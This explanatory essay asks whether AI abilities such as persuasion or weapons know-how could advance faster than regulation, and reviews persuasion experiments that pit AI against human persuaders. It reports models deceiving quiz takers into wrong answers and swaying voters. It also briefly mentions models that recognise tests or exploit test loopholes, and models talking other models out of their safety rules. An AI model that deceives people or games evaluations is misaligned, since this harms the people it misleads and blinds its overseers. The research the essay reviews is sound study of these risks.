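# Could specific AI abilities, such as persuasion or dangerous know-how, advance faster than governments can revise the rules?

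## What the question is and the terms it needs

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software and interpreting images. Researchers call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. Governments have begun to regulate them, and a government that expects AI to improve in visible steps can plan to tighten its rules as those steps occur. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) expected capabilities to rise "continuously and noticeably over years" and regulation to become stricter and broader as they did.

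Suppose a government reviews its AI rules every two years. Three months after a review, a company releases a model that is only slightly better overall than the one before it, but much better at one thing, such as persuading strangers to hand over their savings or guiding an untrained person through making a toxin. The next review is twenty-one months away. The question is whether this can happen, for which abilities, and how much harm could follow before the rules change.

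Legislating early also carries risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI abilities arrive faster than evidence about their risks. Policymakers who act before the evidence arrives may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave people exposed.

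### Gradual progress, narrow capability and response time

Gradual progress means that AI improves through many visible steps over years, with no sudden jump in overall ability. A narrow capability is one specific ability, such as persuasion, which can be stronger or weaker than the system's overall ability. A narrow capability can leap even when overall progress is gradual. Suppose an index averages a model's scores on fifty tests. If one score rises from 10 to 90 between two versions and the others stay the same, the index rises by only 1.6 points, and someone who watched only the index would notice nothing unusual.

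Models' abilities are uneven partly because models learn from examples, which are plentiful for some subjects and scarce for others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Developers then apply post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. They can aim this training at particular skills, so some abilities can improve faster than others.

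Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, shows how widely one model's abilities can vary. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used it to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). That same month, Zhang, Tao and colleagues reported in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) that the model solved 3.5% of 85 visual puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. This may be because such models encode an image once, whereas a person keeps looking back at it. Coding agents, which could write and run their own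 image-analysis programs, solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the puzzles, so the tools around a model also affect what it can do.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the best of eight models solved only 27.5% of counting questions that people find easy. They had removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every score. These examples show an ability that lags behind a model's others, while the worry about regulation concerns one that runs ahead of them.

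Response time is the time from the first public evidence of an ability until a rule about it applies and authorities can enforce that rule. It excludes any earlier months in which only the developer knows about the ability. It continues after parliament passes a law, because the law may take effect in stages.

### What "outpace" can mean

People have complained that law lags behind technology since at least the time of the railways. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, warned that describing this as a race treats law and technology as if each were a single thing with a measurable position. The article instead describes four problems: a new activity may need its own law, lawyers may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, and the premise behind an old rule may no longer hold. For a government trying to keep up with an AI ability, it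 helps to distinguish between lacking a rule, having a rule with inadequate coverage, and lacking the power to enforce a rule.

Sometimes no rule exists. In vitro fertilisation, one of Bennett Moses's examples, created embryos outside the body, which raised questions that had not arisen when earlier laws were written.

In other cases a rule exists but does not cover the ability. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Legislators later added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The added bans apply from 2 December 2026,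 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That is 22 months after the original prohibitions, although other laws may have covered some of the same conduct sooner.

A rule can also cover an ability before anyone has the power to enforce it. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until a year later, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

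### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement or deceives them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes this distinction and notes that people often confuse the two.

Other researchers use the words differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion as the umbrella term and divide it into "rational persuasion" and manipulation. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. An earlier definition of persuasion, in *Artificial Influence* (Burtell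 and Woodside, 2023), is even broader and covers any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended it.

Real conversations often mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. Honest reasons can lead to harm as well. For example, someone may accept a good argument for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The researchers therefore separate process harm, which lies in how one party influences another, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person then believes or does.

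*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Experimenters cannot ethically inflict such harm on volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked. Regulators can therefore have evidence of attempted manipulation before a model's release, but direct evidence of serious harm may have to come from the public's use of it afterwards.

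### Knowledge, help and harm

Tests of dangerous know-how can also measure something well short of harm. A model may correctly answer exam questions about viruses, which shows knowledge, but whether it gives usable help depends on the person using it. One test is whether a novice can complete a laboratory procedure with the model that they could not complete with a search engine. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI help than with other resources.

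Even with an AI's help, a person must want to cause harm, obtain equipment and regulated materials, and carry out a series of difficult steps. Bengio and colleagues report disagreement about how much these barriers still hold novices back. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because a study of real weapons work could break national law or an international treaty. They often substitute harmless tasks that call for similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how well the results apply to weapons work.

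The same steps separate ability from harm in hacking and persuasion. A program can find a flaw in test software without breaking into a defended network, and a chatbot can change someone's answer in a survey without changing their vote. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which has to happen first.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. If regulators tie the threshold to knowledge tests, they may burden models that pose little danger in practice, but if they tie it to recorded harm, the safeguards will come only after people have been hurt.

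### How to read an experiment and its effect size

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to receive a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to join a control group that does not receive it. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, politics, mood and other respects, so any later difference between them is due to either the treatment or luck. Comparing people's views before and after a conversation, without a control group, gives weaker evidence because their answers can change for other reasons.

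Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a topic in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal, while the control group read information cards. Everyone then rated the belief again and made choices with real stakes, including whether to commit money. Because the cards also favoured one side, the comparison measures the effect of the conversation beyond that of slanted reading material. The measured effect might be larger against a control group that read nothing.

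The persuasive effect is the average change in stated agreement or behaviour that a persuasive message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. For example, 500 people talk to a chatbot and 500 people with similar initial views do not. Afterwards, average agreement with a policy is 58 among those who talked and 50 in the control group. The effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points, or units on the 0–100 scale. In relative terms, agreement is 16 per cent higher, because 8 is 16 per cent of 50. Simon likens a shift of around ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

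An average change of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that one person in ten moved by eighty and nobody else moved. Percentage points can also measure differences in shares of people. If 28% of one group donate and 20% of another do, the difference is eight points. A table of persuasion studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists changes in error rates alongside changes in belief, both in percentage points, so a larger number in the table does not necessarily mean a more persuasive system.

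To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the SD in the imagined experiment is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to the chatbot would agree more strongly than about 63% of the control group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The result depends on the sample, so the same eight-point effect would be 0.4 SD among people whose answers have an SD of 20.

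Chance differences between groups tend to shrink as the groups get larger. For two groups of *n* people each, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × SD × √(2/*n*). In the example, this is 3 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect of roughly 5 to 11 points. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be almost 10 points, and an effect of 8 points would be hard to tell from none. Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many analyses and keeping the most striking result. A preregistered study guards against this because the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data.

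### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can show that a sudden gain in one ability is possible while AI as a whole improves smoothly, and what would make such a gain more likely. They cannot show how often such gains happen. Controlled experiments can show that a model caused a change, though often in paid participants who have agreed to concentrate. A field experiment, which is a randomised experiment in conditions close to ordinary life, is closer to what a campaigner or fraudster would face.

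Trends measured across successive models indicate how fast an ability is advancing, provided the tests still resemble the dangerous task. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and performance in real use, so a rapid rise in test scores may overstate the real-world change. Incident records and companies' reports of misuse show what people do with AI systems, but they omit whatever nobody detects or reports, and they seldom show what the same people would have managed without AI.

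Unlike the evidence above, histories of rule-making show how long governments have actually taken to respond, but the cases are few and each has its own politics. Comparing past forecasts with later events tests how well experts can foresee new abilities. If they can predict an ability well before it appears, legislators can begin drafting rules before the response time starts.

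## Why specific abilities might outrun the rules, and why they might not

Barnett published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* the week President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain hosted the first international summit on the subject. Many people who worried about advanced AI had assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Barnett thought this now looked false, and gave an argument with three main premises.

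One premise of Barnett's argument is that abilities arrive with warning. If AI improves visibly over years, researchers can learn each model's risks, and demonstrate and study its failures, before stronger models appear. Another is that people care about safety. Barnett called this natural, and noted that people often think ahead and take expert advice. By late 2023 there had been a congressional hearing, an open letter calling for a pause and a statement by leading scientists that mentioned extinction, although AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. The third is that regulators tighten the rules as evidence of a problem builds up. Barnett, whose main example was AI that deceives people, gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting such deception before 2035.

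The events of 2023 support the premise about public concern much better than the one about regulators. A summit shows that politicians are worried, but not how long they need to turn that worry into an enforceable rule. Harrison Durland, commenting on the essay, asked for case studies of how often political talk leads to action, and feared that governments would delay or dilute their plans and then move on to the next crisis. In the same discussion, Barnett wrote that the important question was whether governments had the tools to adapt policy to the best evidence at any given moment.

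### How one ability could get ahead

Barnett's argument concerns AI capabilities in general, but one ability can advance quickly while average progress stays smooth, and that ability alone may be enough to cause harm. A fraudster can use a persuasive chatbot to talk people out of their savings even if it can't prove theorems or count the objects in a photograph. Economic statistics would also give little warning, because the abilities that cause harm may not be the ones that raise output.

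A steadily improving ability can suddenly become useful once it is reliable enough to depend on. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of AI coding tools, which it describes as somewhat useful in February 2025 and as revolutionising programming by November, although the newer model was only incrementally better than earlier ones. Nine months is very little time to write a law, but the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had launched in June 2021, so anyone who took that as the first evidence had more than four years.

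The essay's other main example is chess, with figures from Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts how two players will score against each other from the gap between their ratings. If the computer's rating is *D* points above the human's, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). A computer rated 600 points below the human scores about 3%, and an equally rated one scores 50%. To go from 10% to 90%, a computer must gain about 760 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Jones says this change took ten years, which would require about 76 points a year.

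Someone who counted only chess computers' wins would have seen almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid change, while someone who followed their ratings could have foreseen that change decades ahead. Gradual progress therefore helps a government only if somebody measures it, and dangerous abilities mostly lack an agreed scale like chess ratings.

One ability can also advance faster than a system's others. The LessWrong essay instead assumes that dangerous abilities rise with general intelligence and may arrive close together, in which case general progress would give some warning of each. *There is no IQ for AI* rejects the idea of a single scale. It criticises a common story in which AI passes thresholds that everyone recognises, a few frightening incidents follow, and coordination then becomes easier. If abilities do not rise together, a model's score in mathematics is a poor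 guide to how well it persuades, and a regulator has to test for each dangerous ability separately.

Writers on AI risk singled out persuasion early. In his 2020 post *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, argued that AI built to persuade could badly damage a society's ability to reason before anyone built AI with human-level general intelligence. Burtell and Woodside warned in 2023 that highly persuasive AI, if it became ubiquitous, could contribute to people losing control of their own future. In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

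Altman offered no measurements, and other experts expected the opposite. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible. If so, AI persuasion could not reach a dangerous level, however fast it improved. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on both predictions.

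### Why rules tend to come late

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the institutions that oversee it. Legislatures deadlock, agencies must follow long procedures to change a rule, and courts may take years to decide one case. Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays on the problem edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), gives the example of privacy regulations. Their drafters described information technology as it was at the time, and new practices soon fell outside the wording. Such a regulation stays in force but covers less and less of what people do.

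Even a faster legislature would not know early on which harms to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. Collingridge recalled a British royal commission of the early 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. Once the effects are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

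Open-weight AI models become hard to control as soon as they are released, because the developer publishes the numerical parameters that make them work and anyone can then run a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on a company's own computers. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, a new rule can restrict future models but not the copies people already have.

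Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that is close to Collingridge's but puts more stress on how slowly evidence accumulates. They attribute the delay partly to developers' commercial reasons for keeping information to themselves and partly to new abilities that sometimes emerge unpredictably. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the test, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens Barnett's premise about warning, because gradual progress gives no warning if the tests do not detect it.

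In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies accepted this burden even though nobody had demonstrated the danger. A government that wants to impose such a burden by law usually has to persuade a legislature first, which is hard to do when tests have only failed to rule out a danger.

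### A simple timing relation

A little arithmetic shows when a rule will be late. Suppose that an ability doubles in strength every *d* months and will become dangerous after *k* more doublings. The time left is *k* × *d* months. If the response time is *R* months, counted from the same moment, the rule is late when

*R* > *k* × *d*.

A hypothetical ability at one eighth of the dangerous level would become dangerous after doubling three times. If a government needs 36 months to put a rule in place and the ability doubles every 6 months, the ability becomes dangerous after 18 months and the rule arrives 18 months too late. If the ability doubles every 15 months, it becomes dangerous after 45 months and the rule is in place 9 months early. The rule arrives just as the ability becomes dangerous if the doubling time is 12 months.

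The relation also shows how early the government needs a warning. If the ability doubles every 6 months, this government must start work six doublings ahead, when the ability is at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level and may seem trivial. If it doubles every 15 months, the government can wait until the ability is at nearly a fifth of that level.

Short doubling times do occur. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months. But this is the doubling time for the length of ordinary programming tasks, and danger may not grow at the same rate.

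Some quantities cannot keep doubling. A persuasive effect of 8 points on a 100-point scale would reach 64 after three doublings and could not double again. Other dangers depend on a chain of steps. Suppose a novice attempts a five-step laboratory procedure, with the same independent chance of getting each step right. A 50% chance per step gives a 3% chance of completing the procedure, 80% gives 33%, and 95% gives 77%. A model's help with each step might therefore improve gradually while the danger stays low for years and then rises steeply.

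The level at which an ability becomes dangerous is also uncertain, since it depends on what attackers want and how well their targets can defend themselves. If an ability doubles every 12 months and governments take 36 months to respond, the rule arrives a year late if danger is two doublings away and a year early if it is four away. Few experts would claim to know the distance that precisely. Companies may also keep abilities secret. If a company does so for a year and the ability doubles every 6 months, it is two doublings closer to danger when the public first sees it.

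The relation also doesn't measure how much harm a late rule allows. A rule made a month after a wave of fraud begins may still prevent most of the losses, but one made a month after an engineered virus is released may prevent none. We can still use the relation to sort the replies to the objection, because each reply changes one of the relation's terms.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects society only when people build applications with it and change their habits and organisations to use them, and that this takes decades. They point out that electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. They expect caution to slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. A commercial tool for predicting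 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Slow adoption adds a delay of *a* months between when an ability is strong enough to do harm and when enough people use it for the harm to occur. The rule is then late only if *R* > *k* × *d* + *a*. In the fast example above, an adoption delay of 24 months would make the rule 6 months early instead of 18 months late.

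Whether adoption looks slow depends on how it is measured. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they stress that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They add that many AI tools are cheaper to try than a computer was to buy. Hours of use are a better guide to economic change than the number of users, but a single conversation can be enough to cause some harms.

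Harmful uses may also spread differently from helpful ones. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised this point in a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She observed that full automation of work must wait for the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, while the first serious harm can come from the least conservative. Regulation and caution don't restrain criminals as they do hospitals. Narayanan thought the world was fairly well placed against hacking but in a "terrible position" on pandemics, even without AI, and was unsure how much AI added to the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all.

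The delay *a* therefore depends on the ability. For know-how that could help a single poisoner, it may be close to zero. Someone who wants to swing an election needs to reach many people, which normally takes time and money. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so much of the adoption needed for this kind of persuasion has already happened. An update to one of these chatbots could put a more persuasive model in front of its users without them having to change their habits.

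Narayanan and Kapoor present slow adoption as only a partial answer. They accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time, although they had seen no such case in consequential tasks. They also consider slow regulation a problem even if adoption does not speed up.

### Laws that already apply

If a rule covers an ability before it exists, governments need time only to enforce it. Fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses a letter, a telephone or an AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk sectors in the United States are already heavily regulated, whether or not anyone uses AI. They think people who call AI a "wild west" are looking only for rules about models. Some laws impose general duties, such as not deceiving customers, and leave the technical details open. Lawyers call this principles-based regulation, the subject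 of Marchant and Carter's *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (2011).

Broadly worded laws protect people best when the act is already wrong and someone can identify the culprit. Existing law covers a chatbot that lies to obtain money, but may not cover one that moves people towards a lender or a political party with true statements chosen for each listener. Even when a law applies, proving who caused the harm can be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm it causes and regulators have been slow to act. Persuasion by AI is likely to resemble social media in this respect.

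In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Askland adds that officials cannot apply a principle well if they misunderstand the facts. A duty to take "reasonable care" might not need rewriting when a new ability appears, but a judge would still have to learn what the ability is and what precautions were reasonable. Some of the delay then moves from the legislature to the courts. A broad prohibition is also not enough for mass-casualty weapons, because punishment comes after the deaths. It helps to check beforehand, for example by screening orders for dangerous genetic material, whether or not the customer used AI.

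The argument that AI is a normal technology does not count against new laws on present harms, such as misinformation and deepfakes, as a review of the essay points out in Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship.

### Rules made in advance

Legislators can also create a power before they need it and specify the evidence that would trigger its use. Governments can then respond faster, because the slowest steps, those needed to bring a statute into force, are finished before the warning arrives.

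Cotra asked Narayanan to consider a hypothetical randomised trial which found that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox and help them get past identity checks when ordering the DNA. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and would rather tighten those checks and the screening of materials than pause AI development. But he thought some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Cotra replied that a government that got such a result in 2027 might wish it had begun restricting the most capable open models in 2025.

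Neither Cotra nor Narayanan was sure that the benefits of having this power would outweigh the drawbacks. Cotra found the question confusing because open models have the large benefit of letting outside researchers study what AI can do. Narayanan saw some value in the power but doubted that it justified the drawbacks without evidence that would-be attackers were being held back by the lack of a model's help. He also thought that governments would lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative risks, and cited the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The two agreed that companies should disclose more about their most capable systems. Disclosure restricts freedom less than a ban does, and it would let the response begin earlier.

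Another weakness of advance rules is that someone must guess which ability to name. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* suggests there are probably many dangerous abilities that nobody is tracking. It gives the example of models that became fairly good at getting other models to ignore their safety rules, although no one had specifically trained them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this uncertainty by proposing resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage whatever form it takes. They borrow the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with risk analysis, precaution and legal liability as ways to govern new technologies. Examples include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. None of these requires officials to predict the next dangerous ability. They will not stop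 a determined attacker by themselves, but they could help officials recognise and respond to new dangers faster.

### Growing used to each new ability, and acting in haste

All these replies depend on someone taking the warning seriously. Computers can now hold a convincing conversation, answer doctoral-level exam questions and find unknown flaws in software, and many people treat each new ability as ordinary within days. Someone in 2003 might reasonably have predicted that governments would be ready for drastic action by this point. If progress comes in small steps, no single step may seem alarming enough to justify a law, so the gradual progress that Barnett counted on for warning might also weaken the response.

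Barnett's essay discusses a version of this worry. Marius Hobbhahn wrote a fictional account of the coming decades in which someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert found this implausible. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, whereas the virus would come from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, so people would fear something worse.

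Schubert's point is convincing for sudden deaths but less so for harms that resemble ones people already tolerate. *AI fire alarm scenarios* predicts that subtle manipulation by AI assistants will be common but too similar to manipulation on social media to cause much more alarm. For self-rewriting malicious software, it gives a 10% chance of a general alarm about AI and a 60% chance of major incidents that never lead to one. These numbers are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that habituation is a bigger obstacle to rules on persuasion than to rules on biological weapons.

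Alarm can also lead to bad decisions. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a shocking event may never come, may come too late or may provoke a confused response. Its example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who did not intend to infringe copyright. Some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography around the world and did little to reduce piracy. Barnett shared part of the essay's concern about confused responses, and worried more about hasty and badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

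Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a rule can lock in the wrong categories. If legislators label the whole insurance industry "high-risk", a program that reads scanned forms may face the same burdens as one that decides which claims to pay. A law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others gives companies little reason to develop better forms of human oversight.

Barnett therefore favoured cautious rule-making guided by experts. This takes time, and how much time a government has depends on the ability. In the example with a doubling time of 15 months, officials could study the problem for another nine months and still be on time. When the doubling time is 6 months, the rule is already a year and a half late, and any further study extends the period without protection.

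## Controlled experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

Sam Altman expected superhuman persuasion to arrive early, while Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test such predictions by giving AI and people the same persuasive task and comparing how persuasive they are. Early comparisons found little difference. More recently, AI has beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers, although its lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

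### Early comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared the persuasiveness of people and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their search, which ended on 22 May 2025, found 112 papers, of which seven met their standards. These seven covered 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (SD), which would be half a point on a 0–100 scale if answers had an SD of 25 points. On that scale, the margin of error ranged from about one point in favor of humans to two points in favor of AI.

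This near-tie is an average of very different results. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already out of date by 2025, and seven gave participants a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured how effective participants thought a vaccination message was, not whether it changed their minds. When the researchers adjusted for model, topic and format together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They urged caution about this result because they had estimated five such effects from only 12 comparisons.

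One of the seven studies paid human persuaders for success to make them try harder. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They randomly chose 354 of them to be persuaders and gave the rest a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

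Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. These figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so a comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, nearly twice as much as human deception did. Since each wrong answer cost quiz takers money, this is a small example of AI persuading people to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no training in persuasion.

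AI's lead over human persuaders also depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did not significantly outperform people overall, though it did when arguing for wrong answers. The follow-up included no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the persuaders from the first experiment.

Both models became less persuasive as quiz takers gained experience with them. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. Most of this decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People can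 evidently learn to distrust an AI that they catch misleading them, but this offers little protection in a single conversation, or against an AI that argues only for claims its listeners cannot check.

### Conversations with voters

Most people care little about a quiz answer and may change it more readily than their vote. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change political preferences. For the American experiment, they recruited 2,306 citizens before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew that the AI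 would try to persuade them.

Exchanging three rounds of messages with the chatbot increased participants' support for its candidate by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the research. People who initially favoured the other candidate moved most. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

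The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* gives an average shift of ten points there. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one participant in ten in those countries, and one in 25 in the United States, reported changing how they intended to vote. Americans may have moved less because most already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris. A further experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation, because the effect again reached double figures when chatbots discussed a local proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people are likely to have had settled views.

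These experiments included no human persuaders, so their results are usually compared with the effects of advertising. AIhub describes the shift among likely Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of political advertisements, and Vargiu and Nai put the effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But participants gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, while an advertisement takes perhaps thirty seconds and can reach millions of people who never agreed to watch it. A campaign volunteer given the same several minutes might also have had a larger effect than an advertisement.

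### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly and tried hard to give the humans a chance of winning. The team included researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which a total of 6,923 people took part as listeners in 18,978 conversations.

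In the first three experiments, each listener first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software then randomly matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o discussing a neutral subject. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. They exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the position again. The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to rely on information, an approach that had worked best in earlier research.

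The human persuaders came from four groups. The 132 laypeople were Prolific members chosen to resemble the British population, and the best tenth of them won a £10 bonus. To find unusually talented people, the researchers then held a three-week, four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific members. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part.

The third group was made up of 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions. The debaters chose the ten positions by voting for those they expected to argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The last group was made up of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

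Every group except the laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their success relative to the AI and averaged about £8. The table gives basic pay, preparation and results, with effects in percentage points compared with the control group.

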